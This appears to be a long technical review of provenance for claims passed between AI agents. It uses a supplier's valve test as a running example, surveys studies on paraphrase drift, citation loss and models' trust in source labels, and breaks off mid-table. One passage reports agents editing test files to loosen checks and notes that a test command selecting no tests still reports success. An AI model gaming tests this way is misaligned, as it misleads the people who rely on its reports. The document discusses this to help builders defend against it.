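In the current version, senders choose which entries to show. If Alice had refused the same refund an hour earlier, B would see only her later approval. B couldn't rule out an earlier refusal by searching the log, because a log can't prove that it has returned every matching entry, according to transparency.dev. Being sure requires downloading the whole log.

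Claims containing "every" or "never" therefore need a different kind of check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of an invented firm that claims "a person approves every external email". To support the claim, an auditor has to match every delivery in the mail gateway's log, which covers all email that left the firm, with a grant from the authorization server. In the example, one email went out after someone clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the server had no grant for it. That email disproves the claim, provided the server's log is complete.

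### Trust in the signer

The protocol requires receivers to trust the signer instead of the agent. This helps because the signer is a small program that doesn't take instructions from web pages. But anyone who steals its key can forge messages, grants and log entries. If one company runs both the agent and the signer, a receiver at another company still has to rely on the first company's honesty. A receipt signed by the service that the agent called, as in *Notarized Agents*, would be more independent, but every service would have to cooperate.

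The program that runs the tools also has to be reliable, and even a correct record can describe a run that tested nothing. For example, the command "go test -run NONE" selects no tests and reports success. A suite can also pass because someone has weakened it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) lists editing test files to loosen their checks among the ways agents get passes they haven't earned. A receiver should decide in advance which test command it will accept and keep the test files where the sending agent can't edit them.

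### Extending the method to documents

The valve report depends on a web page, and version 0.1 can prove little about that page. The closest claim type shows only that the run reached a host, here the supplier's site. If the evidence includes the fetch call and its arguments, the receiver can also see which address the reader agent requested, but not the page's contents.

A developer could add a claim type for pages. A separate gateway would fetch the page and log its address, the time and a hash of the text, and the reader agent would send the stored page with the quoted span. The receiver could then hash the page, check the hash against the log and look for the supplier's sentence at the recorded position. This would prove, without relying on the reader agent's harness, that the page contained "in our own tests" when the gateway fetched it.

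It would not prove that "The X200 valve ran 500 hours in tests without failure" is a fair summary. A gateway can record the fetch, but judging fairness requires comparing the summary with its source. The developer could have a second model make the comparison and log its verdict, but the log would prove only that the model had judged the summary fair, and the model could be wrong.

Even an accurate record of a tool's output can mislead. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research system used by the Pilsudski Institute in New York. Its tools worked correctly, but their output left out details such as search limits and caps on the number of results. In one test, models that checked the answers accepted wrong ones 90 times out of 90. When the tool output included the missing details, they rejected all 90.

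The same could happen with the valve if a search tool returned ten of 200 failure reports without indicating that the results were capped. The gateway would accurately log the ten reports, and an agent could cite the log to support the false claim that only ten exist. The gateway should therefore log the query, the cap and the total number of matches along with the results.

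## Keeping sources through a summary

A hash, signature or log entry covers fixed bytes or a finished event. When the summarizer in the valve chain shortens the reader's note, it writes a new sentence that none of the earlier records cover. Agents rewrite most of what they pass on, so the value of a source record depends on how much of it remains after rewriting.

### One claim through five agents

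Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this with claims from FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims for checking against Wikipedia. They used only claims labeled "not enough info", which the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Each claim went through five agents in a row. Each agent was a fresh model call with the same task of writing "a concise verified summary for the next agent", but it had no new evidence to verify anything with.

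In the baseline runs, an agent saw only the previous agent's text. In the other runs, it received a structured record with the same five fields as the valve's record: claim, source, evidence, support status and history. It then had to return all five fields as a JSON object.

Cao and Dou used five small, open models: Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Granite 3.3 8B. They ran five single-model chains and one mixed chain that used all five models in that fixed order. An output counted as equivalent if a separate model judged that it followed from the original claim and that the original claim followed from it.

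| After the fifth agent | One model, text only | One model, with record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original claim | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Original claim plus added information | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contradicts the original claim | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Average share of the output that is unsupported new detail | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

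In the text-only chains with one model, about two thirds of the loss of equivalence happened at the first agent, which left 74.73% of outputs equivalent. The mixed chain held up longer, but its share of equivalent outputs fell from 79.27% to 41.60% at the fourth agent, Mistral. Because the order of the models never changed, the experiment can't show whether Mistral itself caused the drop or whether another model would have done as badly in that position.

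### A preservation rate for each stage

Cao and Dou also measured whether the record itself survived. An output passes their provenance preservation test if it is valid JSON containing a claim, repeats the support status, source and evidence that the agent received, and has the right history for that stage. With the same model at all five stages, the pass rates were 90.51%, 84.32%, 91.92%, 93.57% and 91.45%, in stage order.

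The weakness of this measure is that it scores each stage separately. The test compares an agent's output with the record that agent received, so an agent that received a record without a source would pass by returning it without one. The last figure, 91.45%, is therefore not the share of records that arrived intact. Cao and Dou acknowledge this and leave measuring whole chains to future work.

The stage rates still allow an estimate. If a failure at one stage made a failure at the next neither more nor less likely, the share of records that survived all five stages would be the product of the rates:

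0.9051 × 0.8432 × 0.9192 × 0.9357 × 0.9145 ≈ 0.600

If failures at different stages are independent, about 60% of records would be complete from start to finish. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 52%, if every failure hit a different record, to 84%, the lowest rate of any stage, if the failures kept hitting the same records. The rates are averages over five models, and a model that garbles the format once probably does so again, so the true figure is more likely to be above 60% than below it.

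For the mixed chain, the assumption makes little difference. The rates at the five stages were 100%, 100%, 99.67%, 64.60% and 99.93%, so between 64.2% and 64.6% of records survived all five. Someone who looked only at the fifth stage would think almost no records had been lost.

Much of this loss is avoidable, because the models had to retype fields that the harness could have copied from its own store.

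### How much of the gain is copying

The record may have helped mainly because agents could copy the claim word for word into the same field, whereas agents told to summarize bare text wrote something new. A FEVER claim is already a short statement, so the agents had nothing to condense.

The mixed chain's results fit this explanation. With the record, all outputs of the first three agents were equivalent to the original claim, and their average distance from it in meaning was 0.000. Reworded sentences are seldom this close, so most of these outputs were probably exact or nearly exact copies.

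A fair test would need another condition, in which agents receive the claim in a JSON field without any source, evidence or history. If equivalence still reached about 96%, the provenance would explain little of the improvement. Cao and Dou did not test this condition, and they leave the contribution of each component to later work.

Copying is still a good way to protect a claim. If the summarizer had copied the reader's sentence about the valve, the words "in its own tests" would have reached the analyst. But a summarizer reducing forty pages to one can't copy everything, and the experiment doesn't show how useful a record is in that situation.

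### What rewording does to a qualifier

When a model rewords a claim, it often changes how certain the claim sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied words that limit a claim, such as "may", "suggest" and "according to". The phrase "in our own tests" limits the valve claim in a similar way. In one of the paper's examples, a radiology report lists a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the model's paraphrase states it as the cause.

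Researchers asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and to rewrite them for newspaper readers or patients. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version sounded more certain. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64.0% of the paraphrased scientific findings differed in certainty from the original. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

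People agree only weakly on such judgments, so the exact percentages are approximate. Belem and colleagues compared the judge with 129 annotators and found that it matched the group's average opinion better than a typical individual did (correlations of 0.47 and 0.34).

Larger models did not solve the problem:

| Model | Scientific findings rewritten as news | Radiology sentences paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
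| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% changed in certainty | 27.4% changed in certainty |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 18.6% |

Human journalists' versions of the same findings differed in certainty in 23.9% of cases, though the journalists were not following the same instructions.

The researchers also had each model paraphrase its own output five times in a row. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round, but with radiology sentences it accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. These sentences contain about three times as many qualifying words as the scientific ones, so there are more to lose in repeated paraphrasing, although Belem and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause.

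Instructions helped only partly. When the prompt told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, the share of changed paraphrases fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the share of changed news versions fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. The models then raised and lowered certainty about equally often, which removed the bias but left many individual claims wrong. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next word, made the distortion worse.

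A builder therefore can't rely on a prompt to keep the valve's qualifier. The supplier's exact sentence has to travel beside the paraphrase.

### Do errors grow along a chain?

Later agents can also correct earlier ones. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, along chains of two or three models. They split each answer into single claims and scored the claims' support from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning weaker support. In chains of three, the score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

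Much of the fall may come from the choice of models rather than from agents correcting each other's errors. In the baseline experiment, GPT-5.3's average score matches the average for first agents to six decimal places, and Llama 3 70B's average matches the third agent's score. GPT-5.3 evidently always went first and Llama always third, so the decline also reflects the difference between the two models. Some of it is still real correction, since GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 when it went last in other chains, against an average of 0.418 when it went first.

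Tracking individual claims from agent to agent is more useful. Agents corrected 35.2% of the tracked claims, reduced the error in 19.4%, left it unchanged in 21.3% and made it worse in 7.3%. They deleted 11.4% of the claims and introduced errors into another 3.8% that had been correct. Deleting claims improves an error score, but it might also remove the warning from a report on valves.

Each of these agents saw the original question and all the earlier answers, not a summary, so it could look back past the agent immediately before it. The summarizer's message doesn't let the analyst do this.

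Errors become harder to find as each agent in a pipeline transforms the last one's output. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 errors in a four-agent chain that analyzes company finances. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, detected 72.0% of them at the first stage and 50.9% at the fourth. Suppose a revenue figure is wrong. It is easy to check against the accounts at first, but once one agent has used it to compute a ratio and another has turned the ratio into a sentence about "healthy margins", the text no longer contains a figure to check.

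The position of the check mattered more than the checking method. With one check at the end of the chain, 58.4% of the planted errors survived, 2.3 percentage points fewer than with no check. With the same verification tools at every handoff, 16.2% survived. Singh and Pawar advise builders with a limited budget to check the first handoff first, because 75.4% of the errors could still be caught there. In the valve chain, the supplier's page and the reader's note are both available at that handoff.

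### Summaries of summaries

An agent at the end of a chain works from a summary of a summary. Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured what this costs. (The Liu who proposed the envelope for claims is someone else.)

The experiment uses 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the player has to set two dials to match two lamps, make one further move and press a button in time. Each play-through, or life, earns up to five marks. An agent that doesn't know the rules fails, while an agent given a 300-character statement of them nearly always succeeds, so a note of that length can hold enough information.

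Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one life each, with each agent passing a 300-character note to the next. All six models learned less in the chain. Over the last four lives, GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.57 marks as a single agent and 4.12 in the chain. The chains lost 19% to 48% of what the same model gained by remembering. The eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four lives, or somewhat fewer for two of the weaker models.

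Unlike the single agent, the chain changes players, has to fit the past into 300 characters, and has each writer work from the previous note instead of the original record. Liu ran two further versions to separate the effects of these differences. The results below are for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where its loss was largest.

| Setup | Source for the writer of each note | Average marks, lives 5 to 8 |
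|---|---|---|
| New agent each life, 300-character note | Previous note and the latest life | 1.65 |
| New agent each life, 300-character note | Complete record of all lives so far | 3.47 |
| New agent each life, no note, receives the complete record | None needed | 4.29 |
| One agent plays every life | None needed | 4.24 |

Writing notes from notes accounts for 1.82 marks, or 70%, of the 2.59-mark gap between the top and bottom rows. Shortening the record to 300 characters accounts for 0.82, and changing the player accounts for none of it. Writing from the record recovered 82% of the loss on GPT-6 Astra's ten worst games, and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra.

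Picking the games with the largest losses probably exaggerates the benefit, since some of those losses will have been bad luck in the original chain. The gain was smaller across all 56 games, where GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost (61%).

Better instructions did not make up for lacking access to the record. Liu asked writers to revise the inherited note, to mark which rules they had verified, or to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. None of these changed the scores much. A longer note did help. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 1.65 with 300 characters to 3.83 with 1,500, probably because the longer note had room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

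Liu's agents had to discover the rules they passed on, whereas the supplier's qualifier was written down from the start, so the loss may not be the same size in the valve chain. As in the valve chain, though, omissions usually persisted. When GPT-6.1 Sol's note stated a rule correctly, the next note also did in 89% of cases, but when a rule was missing, the next note supplied it in only 14%. The analyst is in a worse position than Liu's agents, who could rediscover a missing rule by playing.

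The remedy is to keep the original material outside the agents' contexts and give it to the agent that writes the next summary. In the valve chain, the analyst's harness would supply the supplier's page along with the summarizer's message, and the report writer's harness would do the same. With two hundred pages this takes many tokens, and the harness may have to pass on selected passages instead.

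Repeated merging also loses citations. *ReadingMachine* (2026) describes a system that reads a collection of papers and summarizes their findings by theme in several passes. About a third of the citations were missing from the final text, although the model had a list of the citations it was required to keep. When the developers gave the model the missing citations and told it to insert them, it inserted only about a third of them. At those rates, more than a fifth of the original citations would still be missing.

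### Summaries inside a single agent

An agent can also lose sources without handing anything to another agent. When its working context fills up, the harness replaces that context with a summary so the agent can continue. This is called compaction. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) had models compress their context to about a tenth of its length during search, coding and office tasks. Performance afterwards ranged from 46.0% to 68.5% across models, averaging 56.7%.

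*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found much less damage. For two models with million-token contexts, scores on long tasks were nearly the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. No other method, including one that saved the full earlier context to a file, consistently beat the model's own default summary.

The studies disagree partly because reducing a context to a tenth is harsher than compacting it a little earlier or later. Both also score whether the agent completes its task, which doesn't show whether sources survive. A coding agent can reopen a file that its summary left out and finish the job without remembering where it learned anything.

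The finding about the saved file limits the advice to keep the original record, because a file on disk helps only if the agent opens it at the right moment. Liu's writers had the record in front of them when they wrote. To get the same benefit, a harness should put the relevant source passages into the writer's context instead of leaving the model to fetch them.

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) compared nine coding agents and found that the ones that kept each message's role in a typed field during compaction preserved the origin of content better than those that flattened the messages into plain text.

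### Extract first, then paraphrase

If a model rewrites freely and adds citations afterwards, it has to work out where each sentence came from. The alternative is to select passages from the sources first and let the model reword only those.

B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) tried a simple form of this in *Where did you get that?* A program without a language model picked out the most important sentences, and GPT-3.5 rewrote them as a readable paragraph. Human judges then compared summary sentences with the source sentences that a program had matched to them. On news articles, they judged that the source refuted the summary 5.6% of the time, against 13.3% when GPT-3.5 had summarized the full articles. On security reports, the rates from general analysts were 7.8% and 14.4%. On a collection of social media posts and news about disasters, the rate was 8.9% for both methods.

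The judges saw only about 30 summary sentences per method in each collection, and the test favored the extracts. For the rewritten extracts in the news test, the program had to choose three source sentences from about five, so a good match was likely. Rewording also did damage, as when one paraphrase turned a "likely" network break-in into a "highly likely" one.

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, builds the link between claim and source into every step:

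1. A model splits each document into single claims. For each one it returns the claim in its own words, a word-for-word quotation that backs it, and the document's number.
2. Code finds the quotation in the document and records its position. If it can't find a close enough match, it drops the claim.
3. The system groups claims from different documents that state the same thing. Each group keeps the positions of all its quotations.
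4. A model writes the summary from selected groups and must end every sentence with their identifiers, such as [g3, g7].
5. Code looks up the identifiers. Another model checks whether the quoted passages support each sentence, and the system repairs or deletes sentences that fail.

According to Guan, this guarantees that every sentence in the summary leads to at least one passage in a source, however badly the models perform, because code does the lookup and deletes any sentence without valid identifiers. It does not guarantee that the passage supports the sentence, though it encourages this. The model may misread the passage in step 1, fill in the wrong name or date when it makes the claim self-contained, or merge two claims that differ. The checking model may also be wrong.

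Grouping the claims helped with facts that rest on several documents. Given propositions with known support in at least two documents, Guan's system found 64% of the supporting passages, compared with 38% for a method that selects passages without grouping them and 31% for Guan's system without step 3. In a separate test, human judges rated 89% of the system's claims fully supported, compared with 82% for the passage-selecting method and 68% for a model that summarized and cited in one go.

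People also checked each claim faster, taking 9 seconds instead of the 31 they needed when the citation pointed to a whole document. Most of that saving comes from the short passages, since the passage-selecting method already cut the time to 14 seconds. The system costs about eight times as much as a single model call and takes 65 seconds longer per summary, but a reader makes up the extra time after checking three claims.

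Guan also ran a version that wrote the summary first and then attached citations from the same groups. Its citations were nearly as precise (79% against 84%), but 11% of its sentences had none, so the main benefit of extracting first is that every sentence has a source.

### What merging and entailment checks miss

Suppose a distributor's page says "The X200 ran 500 hours in tests without failure." To decide whether this matches the supplier's claim, Guan's system asks a model whether each claim follows from the other. The distributor's claim follows from the supplier's, but the supplier's detail "in our own tests" does not follow from the distributor's, so a careful model would put the two claims in separate groups. When Guan removed this two-way check, grouping precision fell from 90% to 71%.

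If the system did merge them, the valve claim would have two sources. A reader might take this as independent confirmation even if the distributor had copied the figure from the supplier. The system would also be more likely to select such a claim, since it uses the number of documents behind a claim as a sign of importance. Ten distributors who repeat the supplier's sentence would count as ten documents. The system's record has no field to show that they all depend on one test, so a developer who needs independent sources has to add that field.

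The support check in step 5 can catch "proven reliable", but it will pass the summarizer's sentence, where the problem started. The check tests whether the summary sentence follows from the source, and "The X200 valve ran 500 hours in tests without failure" does follow from the supplier's sentence, even though it leaves out some of the information.

To notice a lost qualifier, a harness also has to check whether the source follows from the summary, as Cao and Dou did when they compared meanings both ways. But every real summary leaves things out, so a two-way check would flag nearly all of them. It is more practical to have the extracting model put the attribution in its own field, such as "tested by: supplier", and have code carry that field along with the claim.

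### Programs that log every merge and paraphrase

Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *GenerationPrograms*, record the rewriting itself. Given a question and numbered source sentences, a model first writes a short Python program instead of an answer. The program can call four operations:

- extract, which takes a source sentence as it is
- paraphrase, which rewords a sentence
- compression, which shortens one
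- fusion, which combines several into one

Code then runs the program and calls a model for each operation. For a report sentence about the valve's test and price, the program might compress sentence 12, from the supplier's page, and fuse the result with sentence 40, from a price list. Code can trace the new sentence to 12 and 40, so the model doesn't have to write the citation.

Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare this with having the model write the answer and its citations together. They gave the citations a single score out of 100, based on whether the citations supported the text and whether all of them were needed.

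| Task | Citations to documents, written by the model | Citations to documents, from the program | Citations to sentences, written by the model | Citations to sentences, from the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 62.7 | 87.1 | 54.2 | 79.4 |
| Long answers | 55.4 | 94.4 | 54.0 | 82.8 |
| Summaries of several news articles | 63.8 | 94.4 | 55.2 | 90.0 |

When GPT-4o wrote its own citations to documents, 25.8% of the sentences in its factual answers and 40.0% in its long answers had none. The program left no sentence uncited, by design, but its answers were slightly worse. The share that matched the expected facts fell from 44.0% to 41.0%, and the overlap between the long answers and the reference answers fell from 39.4 to 32.3. The drop was smaller according to human judges and stronger automatic measures.

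Shortening the documents before the program ran made the citations less exact, even though the shortened versions contained only sentences from the originals. The sentence-level citation score fell from 79.4 to 67.2 on the factual questions and from 82.8 to 65.2 on the long answers. As in Liu's games, the writer did better with the original material.

The program's log breaks the rewriting into small steps that someone can check separately, although, as a derivation record, it doesn't show that the rewriting was sound. If the summarizer had worked this way, its log would contain the supplier's sentence, the compression step and the shorter result, and a reviewer could see which step dropped the phrase. Wan and colleagues used these separate steps to find and correct operations whose output did not follow from their input, which improved the citations further.

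Both systems were built for a single summary. Using either across several hops requires each harness to send its table of identifiers or its program log with the text, and the next harness to extend it. The lists of sources would grow with every merge. A sentence might be traceable to forty passages, but few readers would open them all.

### Which carriers survive

The table compares the five ways of carrying a source when an agent copies text word for word, paraphrases it, or merges several texts into one. A carrier survives if the receiver can still use it to check the new text.

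| Carrier | Copying | Paraphrase | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer | Yes, if the copy includes the identifier | Sometimes. The model has to repeat the identifier and may drop or swap it, unless code attaches it | Sometimes. Models lose citations as they merge, and one list of sources for the whole text no longer shows which source backs which claim |
| Quoted span | Yes. Code finds the same words at the same position | Only in a separate field. A reworded quotation no longer matches the source | Yes, if the harness keeps every span. The spans don't show that the combined claim follows from them |
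| Content credential | Only for the whole signed file. An excerpt fails the hash check | No. The new text has a different hash | No. The merged file needs its own credential, which can name the originals as ingredients |
| Hop signature | Only for the whole signed message | No. The next harness has to sign the new text and link its record to the old one | No. The new record has to include the hash of every incoming record, and a simple linked list has room for one |
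| Log evidence | Yes. The receiver can verify the entries separately from the text | Partly. The entries still prove the event, but the new wording may claim more than that | Partly. Each entry proves its own event and not a conclusion that an agent draws from several |

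## Whether receiving models use provenance

If every harness in the valve chain works, the analyst's model receives the supplier's name, exact sentence and page address in its context, beside the summarizer's sentence. The model can still write "Test results show that the X200 valve is reliable", as it would have without the provenance.

To use a provenance record, a model must detect the source label, assess the source correctly, and adjust its answer accordingly. An experimenter can test for detection by changing the label and seeing whether the output changes. Correct assessment means, for example, giving a supplier's own test less weight than an independent laboratory's. A model can have any of these abilities without the others.

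### Models respond to source labels

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables about the same fictional person, building or organization. The tables differed in one value, such as the location of a headquarters, and the model had to pick one of the two values. Everything in the tables was made up, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The researchers measured how likely each model was to pick each value without sources, then added sources and measured the change. They used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, since a model may favor an option for its position.

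All 13 models shifted toward a table with a named source when the other had the note "No source available", even if the source was an invented username such as @GrantedMortal7505. When both tables had sources, the models generally ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Although the tables alone could not settle the question, most models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when the researchers offered it.

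The label "source: supplier's website", which the builder added to the valve claim as a warning, could therefore make the claim more persuasive than no label would.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found similar behavior in agents that search the web. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scientific papers, and compared search results that met the same requirements. Every model favored some sites over others. They then paired results from favored and disfavored sites and swapped only the displayed sites. The same item did better under the favored name in all 36 combinations of model and request type, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points, and 33 of these differences were statistically significant.

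The preference could outweigh quality. In some pairs, one item met one requirement fewer than the other. Among comparisons where the agent selected exactly one of the two, it selected the worse item 68% of the time if that item came from a favored site and the better one from a disfavored site. With the sites reversed, it selected the worse item 2% of the time. (Both figures are medians across models and types of request.)

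Source labels in images also affect models' credibility judgments. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) changed only the masthead in screenshots of news articles and asked models that accept images whether the source was credible. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the odds of "yes" over "no" were more than 500 to 1 for *The New York Times* and about 1 to 100 for the *National Enquirer*. In a test that also varied how well the article cited its evidence, the brand moved the odds about 1.8 times as much as the citations did. A logo without any readable name was enough to rank the outlets, so a harness that strips source names from text but passes on screenshots does not hide the source.

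### Popularity counts for more than reliability

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models respond more to reliable sources. In their benchmark, Learn2Discern, a model first answers a numeric question, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. The researchers then tell it what figure a named news site gives, ask again, and record how far its answer moves. The figure is between a third and three times the true value. The site is one of 132 for which earlier research had combined several reliability ratings into one score. The researchers ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.

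A model that weighs sources well should change its answer more when a figure comes from a reliable site. The rank correlation between the size of the change and the site's reliability, which is 0 if reliability makes no difference, was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model. The true answers vary greatly in size, which adds noise to this correlation, but when the researchers compared two sites on the same question with the same distortion, the models still changed their answers more for the more reliable site only 51% or 52% of the time. Across all models, the correlation was only 0.07 with a site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures but no better at telling sources apart.

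This failure could occur because a model misjudges the sites, or because it judges them well and then doesn't use its judgement. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site's reliability before answering again. The ratings correlated with the reference scores at 0.41, so they were partly accurate but often wrong. The size of the move correlated with the model's own rating at 0.46 and with the reference score at only 0.089.

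Once a model had written down a rating, it used it to a fair degree, and much of the remaining error came from the ratings themselves. The researchers treat the gap between 0.46 and 1 as a failure to apply the ratings. That overstates the failure, because a model also has little reason to change its first answer when the site's figure is close to it.

These effects are weaker than those in the searches that Song and colleagues studied, where agents chose between items that met the same requirements, so the source could decide the choice. The models in Learn2Discern had a single outside figure to weigh against their own earlier answer, and all the sources were news sites, which differ less from one another than a government agency and a random username do. This suggests that a label has its largest effect when the options are otherwise equal. The analyst in the valve chain has only one claim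 about the valve, with nothing to compare it to.

### Knowing that a source is bad and using it anyway

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) uses three tasks to test whether models disregard untrustworthy sources when the prompt tells them to. The documents, generated with GPT-4o, describe fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources, from Encyclopedia Britannica to fan fiction and unattributed conspiracy texts. Each document is labeled with its source.

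- **Ignoring:** The model sees one dubious document among 15 irrelevant ones and answers a question that only the dubious one covers. It should decline to answer.
- **Contradiction:** A reliable and a dubious document give slightly different figures. The model should give the reliable one.
- **Filtering:** The model summarizes a reliable and a dubious document. It should leave out facts that appear only in the dubious one.

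The table gives error rates when the dubious document was an unattributed text. In the contradiction and filtering tasks, the reliable document was in the style of Encyclopedia Britannica.

| Model | Ignoring | Contradiction | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
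| o3 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |

Every model could identify the better source when asked separately. o3 gave the encyclopedia's figure about 98% of the time when it had both documents, but always repeated the unattributed text's figure when it had only that text. In one filtering run, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary included a grant program that appears only in the fan fiction.

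The ignoring task is the closest to the analyst's position, and it produced by far the most errors. But the test counted anything except declining to answer as an error, so a model that gave the figure and named its dubious source would also have failed, even though that would be a good answer about the valve. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Fluent and repeated text

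Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the contradiction task with 413 pairs of real news articles. Each pair had one article from Reuters and one from a site that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable, and the researchers planted a trivial disagreement between them, such as the color of a politician's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8%, up from an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 24.0%, up from 9.3%. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the real articles were harder to tell apart because their styles were more similar.

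If so, the models had been relying partly on style, a cue that agents' messages remove. A summarizer would write up a conspiracy text and an encyclopedia article in the same neutral style, leaving the analyst with only the label.

Repetition can also outweigh a label. Schuster and colleagues showed models a government agency's table once and a social media user's conflicting table twice. All 13 models then favored the user, although they had generally ranked such users below governments. How the researchers presented the duplicate made a large difference:

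| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift from the result without the duplicate |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that named both users | 6.2 points |

The models responded mainly to the repeated text and much less to the number of people it came from. In a chain, the same sentence can easily reach an agent twice, for example in the reader's note and in the summarizer's message. The harness can merge identical claims into one entry that lists every source, as in the last row.

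Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped only partly. The researchers also fine-tuned one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the duplicate. Combined with a credibility prompt, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government source competed with an unattributed table, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

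All of these tests forced the models to choose an answer without reasoning first. Models that reason did better in the contradiction task above, so they may also be less swayed by repetition.

### Training a model to use another agent's record

A source can also be another agent with a history of right and wrong answers. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models five earlier questions with answers from two other agents, called peers, followed by a new question that both peers had answered. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained two small models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer.

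The training usually raised accuracy, but not by teaching the models to use the peers' history. The researchers reversed the peers at test time so that the previously reliable one was wrong, which should have hurt a model that relied on the record. When the peers showed their reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy started at 86.5% on both math and coding problems, then fell only to 81.1% on math and rose to 89.2% on coding. It was judging the new reasoning and mostly ignoring who had written it. It was also poor at rejecting bad reasoning, since its accuracy dropped to 48.7% on math and 32.4% on coding when both peers were wrong.

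Epistemic Context Learning splits the task into two steps:

1. The model sees only the history, writes a profile of the peers and names the most reliable one.
2. The model sees the profile, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history.

Because the model writes the profile before it sees the new answers, a fluent answer can't influence its view of the peers. Training rewards naming the reliable peer in step 1 and answering correctly in step 2. After this training, Qwen 2.5-3B got every test question right on both the math and coding sets when the peers showed their reasoning. When they gave only answers, its accuracy rose from 73.0% to 81.1% on math and from 75.7% to 89.2% on coding. Adding the reward for naming the reliable peer without separating the steps reduced accuracy on math with answers only to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the name from the new answers.

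Larger models benefited from the two steps without training. In a harder test with four peers, one peer was always right and the other three gave wrong answers with small planted errors. On difficult science questions, with answers only, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 90.0% to 100.0% and GPT-5.2 from 92.5% to 97.5%, while GPT-5-mini fell from 87.5% to 85.0%. The test had only 40 questions, so these are differences of one to four questions. Few real agents have as clear a record as the peer that was always right.

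*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), a different paper from *Attributable by Construction*, found that some models use a record of sources' past accuracy without any special procedure. The prompt contained a log of twenty weeks of river forecasts by two fictional villagers, one right 18 times and the other 10 times. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated how likely various claims were on a scale from 0 to 100.

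All six models rated a new river forecast higher when the better forecaster endorsed it, by 15.5 to 41.1 points. For claims about hidden natural causes, such as a fever that came from the goat pens, the advantage was 18.2 to 30.3 points in five models but only 3.3 in Llama 3.3 70B. For claims about spirits, it was at most 5.8 points. The villagers gave no reasoning, so the models had no persuasive text to weigh against the track record, unlike in the experiments with Qwen 2.5-3B.

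Builders who show a model an agent's record should therefore state what the record covers. An agent that copied prices correctly 18 times out of 20 has not shown that it can summarize a test report, and models differ in how far they generalize from such a record.

### An experiment with a false confidence score

If a model uses labels, a false one can mislead it. Prakash (2026) tested this for messages between agents in *LDP*. The LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP) attaches provenance data to each result, including which model produced it, a confidence score and whether anyone verified it. One agent combined the opinions of three others, which ran on small local models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the quality of the combined answer from 1 to 10, with 15 tasks per condition.

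| Condition | Decision quality (mean ± standard deviation) |
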